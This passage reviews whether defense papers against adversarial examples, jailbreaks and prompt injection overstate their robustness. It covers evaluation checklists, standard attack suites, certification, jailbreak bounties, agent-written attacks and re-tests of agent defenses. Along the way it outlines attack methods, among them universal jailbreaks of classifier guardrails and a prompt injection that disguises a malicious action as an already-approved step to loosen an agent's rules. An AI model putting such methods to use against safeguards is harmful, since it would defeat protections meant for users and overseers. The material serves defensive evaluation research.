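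The layers also made the model much less useful. All seven together refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with 8% for the model alone. That included 23 of 100 harmless requests that no single safeguard had refused. And the guardrail's strength depended on the attack, since a different one with a much smaller budget got past it 19% of the time.

These results come from small, old models and from layers that, unlike Facebook's, don't limit the number of attempts, so layering may still be useful. But they do show that a team can't justify a weak defense just by saying that other layers will catch what it misses. The team has to attack the assembled system with and without the new layer.

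### What a defense paper claims

The two sides mostly disagree about how to interpret a defense paper's claims. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* sets the strict standard that a defense must withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in a defense that stops only attackers with limited knowledge, because such attackers are more common. Both positions are reasonable, but they require different evidence.

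| Claim | What would refute it | What the paper should report |
|---|---|---|
| No attacker within the threat model succeeds more often than stated | A stronger attack within the threat model | Results of the best adaptive attack |
| Attacks become more expensive | A cheaper attack | The lowest known cost with and without the defense, including human time |
| The defense stops attacks now in use | Current attackers getting through | Results on real attacks, and how quickly attackers adapt |
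| The defense improves a layered system | No improvement in the whole system | Attack success and false refusals with and without the layer |

By this test, critics did not judge most of the well-known image defenses too harshly. Researchers whose defenses failed the 2018 re-test can't object that attackers with full access are rare, because they chose that threat model themselves. Gilmer and colleagues agree that anyone who claims to improve security has a responsibility to model the threat realistically. They suggest that researchers who can't name a realistic attacker instead present their work as a contribution to machine learning.

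The complaint is more justified for some of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner broke in 2017. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a detector that fails against an attacker who has studied it may still help a defender who can retrain after each new attack, a possibility Carlini and Wagner did not discuss. Spam filters work under similar conditions, and people use them even though they make mistakes. But the papers proposing the detectors would have needed to say that they offered this kind of protection and test how long it lasted.

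Carlini and the dissenters both see value in a narrow claim that holds up. But if Carlini is right that conferences reject defenses with narrow claims, authors have little reason to make them.

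## Whether guidance and checklists made claims more accurate

Since 2019, researchers have published a detailed guide to testing defenses, diagnostic software and audits of common mistakes. Authors have changed how they test and what they report, but there is little evidence that their robustness figures became more accurate. If papers overstate the security of defenses mainly because authors and reviewers don't know how to test them, these resources should have made the figures more accurate.

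### The 2019 guide

Carlini and colleagues wrote *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* for people who build or review defenses. They published its source files, invited others to improve it, and expected to revise it as new mistakes replaced the old ones. Its checklist has three tiers: severe flaws that can invalidate a paper's claims, common pitfalls that don't apply to every defense, and special cases. The team included each item because they knew of several failed evaluations in which following it would have revealed the flaw.

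| Advice | Error it should expose |
|---|---|
| State what the attacker wants, knows and can do | A claim too vague to test |
| Attack the whole defense with an attack designed for it | A borrowed attack that fails for incidental reasons |
| Double the number of attack steps and check that success doesn't rise | A search that stopped too early |
| Raise the cap until accuracy falls to the level of guessing | A search that misses adversarial examples that must exist |
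| Fix the defense's random choices and attack again | An attack that fails even without the randomness that supposedly stops it |
| Try at least 10,000 random changes per image | A gradient-based search that does worse than guessing |
| Remove the parts meant to provide security and attack what remains | A harmless-looking component that disables the attack |
| Run any new attack on a defense already known to be weak | An attack that never works on anything |
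| Quote an earlier defense's accuracy under the strongest known attack | A comparison with a figure that is already known to be wrong |
| Release the code and the trained model | Mistakes that readers can't see in the paper |

Several of these items would have caught errors described earlier. Doubling the number of steps would have exposed the weakness of the ensemble whose developers stopped at ten steps. The second-to-last item covers the kind of mistake SABRE made in its comparison with ME-Net.

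Carlini and colleagues call the items on their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient", and the first item is a warning against following the list mindlessly. They thought a useless defense could probably satisfy every item, and they knew that Mądry's adversarial training, one of the strongest defenses, did not satisfy all of them.

A check can also reassure authors who misread its result. The error-correcting codes ensemble paper relied on one of the guide's tests but overlooked that the results in its own figure failed another. SABRE still misunderstood the term "adaptive attack" five years after the guide came out.

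### More adaptive attacks, but no sounder results

The clearest change is that more authors attack their own defenses. According to Tramèr and colleagues, the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all in 2020. They attribute the rise to community efforts and guidelines. The rise from 2017 to 2018 came before the 2019 guide, so the guide can't explain that part.

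Defenses did no better in re-tests over the same period. Attackers broke seven of nine in 2018 and all thirteen in 2020. Chance could easily explain the difference, so it doesn't show that defenses got worse. If two of the 22 defenses were sound and all 22 were split at random between the two studies, both sound ones would land in the 2018 study about 16% of the time. The studies also chose their targets differently.

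Not all thirteen are a fair test of the guide, either. Pintor and colleagues write that all of them came out after it, but the paper on the robust sparse Fourier transform dates from 2018. The five from 2020 all failed, even though their authors probably had time to read the guide.

A sample this small could miss a real improvement, partly because the guide may have kept some bad papers from being published. Suppose, for example, that teams build 100 weak defenses and ten sound ones. Before the guide, 90 of the weak defenses pass their authors' tests, so 90 of the 100 published defenses are breakable. If the guide halves the number of weak defenses that pass, 45 of the 55 published defenses are breakable, and the breakable share falls only from 90% to 82%.

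In this example the guide prevented half of the false claims, yet the share of published defenses that fail a re-test fell only from 90% to 82%. A team that re-tested thirteen random defenses would break all of them about 23% of the time before the guide and 5% of the time after it. The 2020 result is therefore some evidence against a large improvement, but doesn't rule one out.

There is no controlled evidence on whether guidance and checklists made claims more accurate. A conference could test this by requiring a particular check for a randomly chosen half of its defense submissions, then having the same attackers re-test defenses from both halves.

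Tramèr and colleagues suspected that earlier guidance was incomplete, because papers that broke defenses usually presented only the successful attack and not how it was found. Many researchers then tested their own defenses with an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier one, without changing it to suit the new defense. The 2020 paper therefore describes how the team developed each of its thirteen attacks, starting with their first reading of the defense paper and their initial guesses about the defense's weak points.

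If that diagnosis is right, authors knew they needed an adaptive attack but did not know how to invent one. However, the same behavior also fits the view that authors gain from weak tests, because a borrowed adaptive attack takes little work, satisfies a reviewer who looks for one, and probably doesn't lower the defense's score.

In 2020, Carlini could not decide whether defenses were improving. He saw a good case that evaluations were improving, because people were at least trying to attack their own defenses. In almost all cases, however, they still did it incorrectly.

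### Software that looks for failed attacks

Pintor and colleagues argue that researchers mostly neglected the guide because it is hard to apply. "Neglected" is too strong, given the rise in adaptive attacks, but many of the guide's checks do require judgment. Pintor and colleagues built six automatic measurements. Four detect problems that researchers already knew about. The other two detect problems that the team was the first to identify: a search that throws away an adversarial example it has found, and one that gets stuck where the loss is flat. The software flags an attack if:

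- the gradient is zero or the computer can't calculate it
- the loss varies by 10% or more among 100 random points very close to the image
- the search found an adversarial example but returned a different image
- the search was still making progress when it stopped
- the attack fools a simplified copy of the model but not the real one
- the attack fails even with no limit on changes to the image

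The fourth measurement shows how a vague instruction, to run the attack for long enough, can become a number. In this version of the search, the attacker tries to lower the loss. If $\hat L^{(i)}$ is the lowest loss found by step $i$ of an $n$-step attack, the software computes the share of all progress that came in the last $k$ steps:

$$D = \frac{\hat L^{(n-k)} - \hat L^{(n)}}{\max_i \hat L^{(i)} - \min_i \hat L^{(i)}}$$

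With $k = 10$, it flags the attack if $D$, the share of the total drop in loss that occurs in the last ten steps, is at least 1%. An attack that lowers the loss from 5 to 3 overall, and from 3.1 to 3 in the last ten steps, has $D = 0.1/2 = 5\%$, so it is flagged and needs more steps.

The checks can also show that a repaired attack is still too weak. For k-winners-take-all, the repairs lowered measured accuracy from 67% to 9%, but two of the six checks still flagged the repaired attack on some images. They were right to, since Tramèr and colleagues had already built a stronger attack.

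The software finds problems more easily than it fixes them. Adding steps or returning the right image is simple, but if an attack targets the wrong part of a defense or gets stuck where the loss is flat, a person usually has to design a new objective for it. Pintor and colleagues acknowledge that repairs for these last two problems are hard to automate. The same repairs were also the hard part of many attacks in the 2020 study.

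### Planting an adversarial example

*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposed a more direct test than looking for signs of failure. Evaluators change the model so that an adversarial example definitely exists, then check whether the attack used to evaluate the defense can find it. This test later exposed the weak attack on the multi-resolution image defense.

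For each test image, the tester makes some copies with small changes and at least one copy changed by the maximum the cap allows. The tester then replaces the model's last layer with a new one trained to tell the slightly changed copies from the fully changed ones. If the new layer separates them perfectly, the fully changed copies are adversarial examples for the new model. The paper's attack passes the test if it succeeds on at least 95% of the images.

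The earlier one-pixel model shows why this works. The pixel's brightness is 0.53, changes are capped at 0.1, and the defense rounds brightness to the nearest tenth. Slightly changed copies at 0.52 and 0.54 both round to 0.5, while a fully changed copy at 0.63 rounds to 0.6. The new last layer learns to output "near" for 0.5 and "far" for 0.6. Plain PGD still has a gradient of zero, so it stays at 0.53 and fails the test. An attack that ignores the rounding when computing gradients moves to 0.56 in one step and passes, because 0.56 rounds to 0.6.

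Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of thirteen peer-reviewed defenses. (Some, but not all, of these were also among the thirteen from 2020.) Other researchers had already broken eleven of the defenses Zimmermann's team tested, and the test flagged nine of those. It also flagged the two unbroken defenses, and the team then broke both.

For one of those two defenses, the original attack found the planted example for only 4% of images. The code had let part of the network keep changing its settings during the attack. Fixing this and running 75 steps instead of 20 lowered the defense's accuracy from 60% to 1% or less. The other defense was a detector, but the original evaluation had attacked only the classifier behind it. That defense's accuracy fell from 99% to below 12%. These two cases are the best evidence that a diagnostic test can reveal a false claim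 before anyone knows how to break the defense.

The test missed two flawed evaluations. In one, the attack pushed the model away from its own answer instead of from the correct answer, so when the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The rebuilt model starts with every answer right, so this mistake had no effect in the test. In the other, the planted examples were too easy to find, and random guessing succeeded on more than 75% of the images.

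All thirteen evaluations were flawed, so the experiment measures how many bad evaluations the test catches, not how often it would reject a good one. Four of the later attacks that did break their defenses also failed the test, so an attack can refute a claim and still fail. The method also needs changes for models with an unusual last layer, and Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that researchers who propose defenses with such models design their own version.

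These results come from experts applying the test to old papers. They don't show that ordinary authors use it, or that papers including it make more accurate claims. The multi-resolution defense was published two years after the test, and the attack in its paper would have failed the test.

### Fixed attacks return with language models

When researchers moved from images to language models, many went back to testing defenses on static attack sets. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) names four defenses whose papers left out adaptive attacks, and compares this with the earlier failures of image defenses. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) makes a similar criticism of academic work and cites both the 2019 guide and the 2020 study. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (April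 2026) found that most evaluations of agents still used a fixed attack strategy, and that most did not report how often the defense blocks legitimate actions, although the 2019 guide had listed the equivalent omission for images as a severe flaw.

The best recent count comes from a neighboring subject. A backdoor is hidden behavior that an attacker plants in a model during training and later activates with a trigger, such as a small pattern in an image. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, examined 183 papers that proposed defenses against backdoors, almost all from nine leading conferences between 2018 and 2025. About 58% considered an adaptive attacker. (The paper's introduction says that defenses are "almost never" tested this way, but the count contradicts it.)

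The share was 67% at security conferences and 55% at AI conferences. With only 48 papers from the security conferences, chance could explain that gap. The count also doesn't measure how good the attacks were. Abad and colleagues have published their data, including which papers tested an adaptive attacker, so another team could re-test a random sample of papers that did and papers that didn't. That would show whether the papers that attempted an adaptive attack made more accurate claims.

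A lack of published advice probably didn't cause the relapse, since advice had been available for years. Some newcomers may not have read it. But adaptive attacks on text also take more resources and work less reliably than attacks on images, so testing against a fixed list of attacks became the easier option again. Telling authors to attack their own defenses seems to work best when doing so is fairly easy.

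The guide also covers only errors its authors had seen. It would not catch the mistake described in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, where the defense receives information during testing that it would not have in real use.

### Audits of security papers

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* examined 30 papers and found that they discussed only 22% of the problems its reviewers identified. The most common problem was unrepresentative data, which affected 90% of the papers. In 73%, the model had learned from information that it would not have in real use.

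The survey of those papers' authors suggests that some of the mistakes took little skill to avoid. For example, 62% said that researchers could easily avoid choosing an unsuitable performance measure, yet more than half of the papers had made this mistake at least in part. But the respondents answered after reading about the mistake, which may have made it seem easier to avoid.

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) is a similar audit for language models, by a team that included three people from the earlier audit. It covered 72 papers from 2023 and 2024, about half of them on the security of language models themselves, and looked for nine mistakes. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed 15.7% of the problems, compared with 22% in the earlier audit. This gives no sign of improvement, but it can't show that researchers had become less candid either, because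 the two audits looked for different mistakes in different kinds of papers.

The most common omission was the exact version of the model used, which 74% of the papers did not identify. None of them mentioned this as a limitation. Evertz and colleagues ran the same attacks on two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and succeeded 4.6% of the time on the first and 16.1% on the second. If a team tested a useless defense on the first version and measured the undefended model on the second, the defense would appear to stop 71% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed.

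### Checklists and badges

A checklist could easily fix an omission like that, because a reviewer can see whether the version number is there. Badges have worked similarly in psychology. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (Bell and Kampman, 2021) cites a journal that began awarding badges to papers with public data or code, after which the share of its papers with public data rose from 3% to 39%.

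That is a large change in what authors shared, but it doesn't show whether their findings became more accurate. A badge works well for data sharing because anyone can confirm in a minute that the data is online, whereas confirming that an attack was strong enough can take an expert weeks.

Machine learning conferences have their own general checklists. Bell and Kampman praise the reproducibility checklists that the field had recently adopted, but point out that the requirements were "never binding", whereas some psychology journals reject papers that don't meet their standards. Stricter enforcement would still miss the main problem with defense papers, because anyone who reruns an attack that stops too early, say after ten steps, will get the same wrong number. On the NeurIPS paper checklist, authors also state whether the claims in their abstract match the paper's results, but a team that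 doesn't realize its attack was weak would honestly answer yes.

Code sharing has a clearer benefit because it makes false claims easier to find. Carlini and colleagues report that the 2018 re-evaluation team spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as attacking them. With working code for every defense, the team could have tested about six times as many in the same time. Sharing code has since become common, and about 80% of the backdoor papers that Abad and colleagues examined came with code.

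Sharing a defense's code helps correct a paper's claims only if somebody uses the code to attack the defense. Carlini and colleagues thought other researchers should keep re-testing defenses even if every paper followed all the advice in the guide.

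## Whether tests run by others made claims more accurate

If developers overstate their defenses because they gain from weak tests, their claims should become more accurate when someone else controls the test. Researchers and companies have tried four ways to give others that control, but each leaves the developers in control of something.

| Reform | Who chooses the attack | Who runs the test | What the developers still control |
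|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attack suite | The suite's designers | Usually the developers, sometimes a leaderboard's maintainers | Whether to add an attack designed for their defense |
| Certified defense | Nobody, because the proof covers every attack within its limit | The developers | The limit on the attacker |
| Public challenge or bounty | The participants | The participants | The target, the prize and the definition of a win |
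| AI agent | The agent | Anyone with working code | Whether their code is public and still runs |

Outside tests are often stronger as well as more independent, which makes their results hard to interpret. When an expert breaks a defense that its developers could not, the reason may be the expert's greater skill rather than a stronger motive to find flaws. A fair comparison would have developers and outsiders run the same attack with the same settings, and standard attack suites come closest to this.

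### Standard attack suites

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that nobody has to tune it. Two of its four attacks are versions of projected gradient descent (PGD) that set the step size automatically. They start with large steps and halve them when the search stops making progress, so a user can't weaken the attack by choosing a bad step size.

These two versions use different losses. One is the standard loss, whose gradient can vanish when a model's scores are very far apart, as in the defense whose wrong classes all scored near −200. The other is a ratio. In its simplest form, with $z_y$ as the correct class's score and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ as the highest and third-highest scores overall, it is

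$$L = -\frac{z_y-\max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

If the correct class scores 5 and the other two score 2 and 1, the loss is −3/4. Multiplying every score by 100 still gives −3/4, so inflating a model's scores can't make the gradient vanish.

AutoAttack's third attack looks for the smallest change to an image that makes the model assign it to another class. The fourth uses no gradients, so it may work even when a defense masks them. It alters random squares of the image and keeps the alterations that make the model's answer worse.

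Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from papers at leading conferences. For all but one, they found lower robust accuracy than the paper had reported, often by more than 10 percentage points. They found these errors without designing a new attack for each defense. But the result doesn't show why the original tests were weaker, since AutoAttack wasn't available at the time.

RobustBench turned the AutoAttack suite into a public leaderboard. Croce and colleagues restricted it to models that have usable gradients, give the same answer each time they see the same input, and don't run a search while classifying, because AutoAttack is less reliable on other models. They also invite outsiders to submit results from adaptive attacks.

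The RobustBench leaderboard seems to have removed some of the error. AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy of nearly every model in the 2020 re-test, whereas the later attacks by Liu and colleagues did so for only about two thirds of the leaderboard's leading models. The comparison is rough because both counts treat a drop of a tenth of a point the same as a drop of 30 points, and the two teams used different attacks.

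A fixed suite can still miss a new kind of defense. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, studied defenses that add a "dummy" partner for every class. A classifier for ten kinds of object then produces 20 scores. In training, the developers steer adversarial images of cats towards the "dummy cat" class, and if that class gets the highest score, the system outputs "cat". With $K$ real classes, and the dummy for class $y$ numbered $y+K$, an attack fools the system only if

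$$\max(z_y,\, z_{y+K}) < \max_{i\notin\{y,\,y+K\}} z_i$$

AutoAttack tries only to make some other class outscore the correct one. Suppose an image of a cat scores 5 for cat, 3 for dummy cat and 1 for dog. AutoAttack might lower cat to 2 and raise dummy cat to 4. That meets its objective, but the system still outputs "cat" because it treats dummy cat as cat. To fool the system, the attack has to get dog's score above both of the others.

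Yu and colleagues built an attack that lowers the scores of the correct class and its dummy class together. It reduced the robust accuracy of a leading dummy-class defense from 58.61% to 29.52%, so the earlier figure was overstated by 29 percentage points. In another comparison, AutoAttack left accuracy at 56.80%, while 100 steps of the new attack reduced it to 35.60%. AutoAttack takes thousands of steps, so it failed because of its objective rather than too few steps.

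Yu and colleagues write that such defenses "strategically exploited" the assumptions behind the standard test. They show how the defense evades AutoAttack, but not that its developers intended this. An outside tester running AutoAttack would have got the same inflated figure, so independent testing would have helped in this case only if the tester had also changed the attack. This supports the view that evaluation is technically hard.

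### Proofs instead of attacks

Developers who put little work into attacking their own defense get a better security score, which gives them an incentive to stop testing early. Certification reverses this incentive, because less work on a proof usually means they can guarantee less and get a worse score.

The most flexible method, randomized smoothing, works with almost any classifier. The system makes many copies of an image, adds fresh random noise to each, classifies them and outputs the most common answer. An attacker who alters the image slightly also changes every noisy copy slightly, which can change only a limited share of the answers.

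Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) give the formula for how far the attacker can move the image without changing the answer, in *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, the leading class gets at least a share $p_A$ of the votes and the runner-up gets at most $p_B$, the guaranteed distance is

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

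Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the brightness values.

Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.5, the leading class gets 90% of the votes and the runner-up gets 10%. Then $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is −1.28, so $r$ is 0.25 × 2.56, or 0.64. In the worst case for the defender, a flat boundary separates the two answers, and the image lies 1.28 standard deviations from it, which is also 0.64. An attacker who moves the image that distance straight towards the boundary splits the vote evenly. No other boundary that gives the same vote shares lets the attacker win with a smaller change.

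The system estimates the shares from a limited number of copies, so the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong. If 900 of 1,000 copies vote for the leading class, the developers can say with 99.9% confidence that its true share is at least about 87%. The guaranteed distance then falls to 0.56. To guarantee a larger distance, they have to test more copies.

A distance of 0.64 is small. The color photographs mentioned earlier have 3,072 brightness values each, so an attacker reaches that distance by changing every value by about 0.012. The usual robustness claim for such images allows every value to change by 0.031, which adds up to a distance of 1.74. A certificate for a distance of 0.64 is therefore much weaker than the usual claim.

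Cullen and colleagues raise the more basic objection that a certificate shows only that the answer stays the same for all nearby images, not that the answer is right or that the image was unaltered when the system received it. Even an adversarial example can have a certificate. They describe a classifier that gives every image the same answer, with the same 75% of the votes, and so can certify every image while being nearly useless.

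Cullen and colleagues conclude that today's guarantees may provide "more security theater than actual security". They say that an attacker who can see the certificates learns where not to search, so developers should show them only to trusted users. Certificates against small pixel changes are also unlikely to cover rotated images, and don't address backdoors or theft of the model.

These are strong objections to relying on certificates in a product, but they matter less for the figures in papers. Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and with a large enough certificate. The constant classifier would score only 10% on ten equally common classes. If the proof and the code are correct, then apart from the small statistical risk, no later attack within the limit can push accuracy below the certified figure.

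Certification has made the numbers more accurate, but authors can still overstate what the numbers mean. A company that hears "guaranteed" without the guarantee's limit may drop protections it still needs. The accuracy of certified figures also doesn't show whether overstatement elsewhere comes from incentives or technical difficulty, because a proof removes both the difficulty of inventing an attack and the temptation to choose a weak one.

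### Challenges and bounties

A bounty gives outside testers a financial reason to break a defense. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports two bounty challenges for guardrails that filter requests and answers about dangerous weapons. Anthropic asked participants for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to every forbidden question on a list. The first challenge used ten questions and offered up to $15,000. The second, a public demo in February 2025, used eight.

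Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the tests of a successor in 2026.

| Test | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First bounty, on a prototype | 183 participants, more than 3,000 hours | No universal jailbreak |
| Public demo | 339 participants, about 3,700 hours, more than 300,000 chats | Four participants or teams answered all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak |
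| Tests of the successor | More than 1,700 hours, 198,000 attempts | One high-risk vulnerability, no universal jailbreak |

The two tests that found no universal jailbreak don't by themselves show that the prototype or the successor was stronger than the system in the demo. If attackers found universal jailbreaks in the demo system at a steady rate of one per 3,700 hours, as they did in the demo, a team testing it for 3,000 hours would find none about 44% of the time, and a team testing it for 1,700 hours would find none about 63% of the time. The attackers and questions also differed between rounds.

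Anthropic has better evidence that the successor improved. The old system checked requests and answers separately, so an attacker could have the model disguise a dangerous chemical as a food flavoring. Letting one filter read both sides of the conversation cut successful jailbreaks in human tests by more than half. The full successor also refused only 0.05% of harmless requests in a month of real use, while the original prototype had refused too many to be practical.

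A prize can also go unclaimed partly because it is too small. An attacker who expects to work 200 hours for a one-in-ten chance at $15,000 would earn $7.50 an hour on average, too little for many experts to bother. Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day of the demo, and the four successful entries came on the sixth and seventh days. It paid out $55,000. The prizes may have drawn better attackers, or attackers may just have needed more time.

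The company running a bounty also decides who has won. Anthropic ruled that one of the four successful entries was universal and another was borderline. The borderline participant had fed the system parts of an answer. An automated grader scored the submissions, and Anthropic later estimated that a better grader would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of them. Few research papers report their grader's error rate.

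In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported an automated attack that beat Constitutional Classifiers, and Anthropic confirmed that the attack would have met its bounty's standard for a universal jailbreak. This doesn't contradict Anthropic's account of the earlier challenges, which reported how many people tried, for how long and with what result, and warned that the system might not stop every universal jailbreak. A later break doesn't change how much effort earlier attackers spent, but it would disprove a claim that the defense stops all attacks.

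Reporting the effort an attack takes also shows improvements that a count of broken systems would miss. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, says that the institute broke every leading AI system it tested, but that the time this took rose from 10 minutes to seven hours for some models over six months. Jailbreaks for biological misuse took about five hours, while those for other harmful content took about 10 minutes, so a company that tests its defenses only on biological weapons can't assume the result holds for other harmful content.

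Outside tests can also compare rival products on the same benchmark, which isn't possible when each paper tests its defense in its own way. The security firm Gray Swan ran the benchmark it used for Claude Opus 4.5 on competing models. The Decoder reports that attacks on some of them succeeded up to 92% of the time.

Large competitions provide many more attempts, but their results depend on who takes part. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports that 1,674 participants made 214,271 attempts at 30 language-model challenges. Automated approaches succeeded 69.5% of the time and manual ones 47.6%. But in the competition that Nasr and colleagues ran, people did better than the automated search. The two contests used different tasks, and participants who knew how to automate an attack may have already been more skilled.

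By mid-2026, disputes over jailbreaks had reached the US government. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) links a government decision that shut down Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, to a flaw that Amazon researchers found in its safeguards. Katie Moussouris, an outside security expert, examined the jailbreak and found it easy. Kovacs reported that Anthropic disputed a separate jailbreak claim, saying that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only public information.

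When Anthropic made the model available again, it started a bounty program for hacking-related jailbreaks and proposed a scale for rating their severity. Quartz (2026) reports that Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to develop the scale. The scale rates jailbreaks by how much an attacker gains, how many tasks the jailbreak works on, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack and how easily others could discover it.

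The total gives a level from 0 to 4, which reviewers may raise but not lower. If the attacker gains nothing beyond existing tools, the level is 0 regardless of the other scores. For example, a jailbreak that got a model to find a famous software flaw would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, but would rate 0 today because every scanner detects it.

A scale like this could make disputes more precise, because a critic could object to one score instead of arguing over whether a jailbreak "counts". But a company that rates jailbreaks of its own product still has a reason to score them low.

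### AI agents as testers

Outside testing by experts is slow, so researchers have tried handing the work to AI agents. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave agents the code of published image defenses and asked them to write attacks. An agent succeeded if it reduced a model's accuracy to less than half its accuracy on unaltered images.

While assembling the test, Carlini and colleagues found that outsiders can check few defenses. They searched about 612,000 papers and found 1,652 that might describe defenses against adversarial examples, then narrowed these by hand to 211 with public code and clearly different ideas. After a few hours' work on each, they could run the code for only 46, mostly because the rest relied on outdated software or lacked instructions.

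The code therefore ran in 46 of 211 cases, or 22%. Comparing 46 with the full 1,652 would make the field look worse than it is, because that larger group included papers on other subjects, papers without code and near-duplicates. Carlini and colleagues stress that their failure to run a defense's code is not evidence that its claims are false. However, nobody can easily re-test those defenses.

Some of the 46 papers had more than one defense or version of the code, which made 51 targets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 13% of them, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke 21%. Of 24 defenses rewritten as clear teaching exercises, the same models broke 75% and 54%, respectively. The newer model was better on real code but worse on the exercises, so a score on such exercises is a poor guide to how well an agent would test real papers.

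The agents worked in stages, and the record for Claude 3.7 Sonnet shows where they failed.

| Stage | Defenses completed, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Run the defense on an image | 31 |
| Obtain a gradient | 22 |
| Attack with a single step | 13 |
| Attack with repeated steps | 11 |

For 20 of the 51 defenses, the agent never got the model running in a form it could attack. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defenses written in an old version of the TensorFlow software, often because they called functions that version lacked. When a defense masked its gradients and the repeated attack failed as a result, the agent never found the right correction. A low success rate therefore reflected the agents' poor programming more than the strength of the defenses.

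The July 2025 version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports higher scores. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defenses, and several agents together broke 37%. The newest of these models dates from 2025, so the scores probably understate what agents can do now.

Even the early agents cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defense in model fees, so running the most expensive one on all 211 candidate defenses would have cost less than $800 if their code had worked. An expert might need three weeks for each defense. Running agents on a random sample of defenses would give a minimum estimate of the share that can be broken. Someone would still have to check the successful attacks, because Carlini and colleagues warn that they may have simplified some defenses or used poor settings. Failed attacks would be only weak evidence that the remaining defenses are sound.

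Researchers have since used agents to develop attacks on language models as well, and *Claudini* (2026) argues that defenses should at least be tested against such automated attacks.

Testing against attacks written by somebody else's agent can already make a defense paper's results less flattering. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defense that tracks the risks an AI agent accumulates during a task, and tests it on four benchmarks. In one, an autonomous agent had written the attacks, which succeeded 38.7% of the time without the defense and 16.5% with it. On the other three, at most 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the defended system.

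If Du and colleagues had used only those three benchmarks, they would have reported near-perfect protection. Better attacks may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers also used a different language model on the harder benchmark. They chose the benchmarks themselves and still published the weaker result.

A test can be weak even when it uses a public attack tool. *APEX* (2026), which presents another defense for AI agents, tried the adaptive attack from *AutoDojo* in one setting and found it little more effective than the original fixed attacks. Like *RAISED*, it left that test out of its results.

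Other developers still don't test against attackers who know their defense. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reviews three defenses for agents that browse the web. One team had prepared its defense for adaptive text attacks, another had tried only a fixed instruction aimed at its guardrail, and the third had not considered tailored attacks.

### A re-test that supported a defense

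Re-tests would be more useful if they could confirm claims as well as refute them. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, a June 2026 re-test of Progent, is one of the few that found that a defense still worked. Progent checks an agent's actions against rules outside the model. The paper tested it in three applications, with eight user tasks in each, and ran the whole test three times on one small model with 7 billion parameters.

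| Application | Attack success with no defense | With Progent, standard attack | With Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The workspace tasks can't show whether Progent works, because the attacks failed there even without it. Leaving them out raises the averages to about 39%, 6% and 4%, but the drop from 39% is still large. The results varied little between the three runs, but each run used the same 24 user tasks, so the consistency shows that the test is repeatable, not that Progent would do as well on other tasks.

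The adaptive attack targeted the language model that writes Progent's rules. It disguised the malicious action as a routine step that someone had already approved, to get the model to write rules that allowed it. The researchers think this disguise also made the malicious instruction less forceful, so the agent ignored it more often. They had not yet tried an attack that uses only permitted actions, which Progent's rules would not block.

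Progent's developers reported success rates of about 0.5% to 4.2% for adaptive attacks, using a stronger model. The outside figures are close to that range, so testing Progent themselves did not lead the developers to obviously overstate its security. But the re-test was not fully independent, because the researchers work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on the same approach, and so had a reason to welcome a good result.

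They also reported that, with Progent in place, the share of user tasks the agent completed under the standard attack fell from 45% to 27%, and the system made about 15 times as many calls to a language model per task. A more demanding re-test would use a stronger model and more tasks, and would pay attackers only if they broke the defense.
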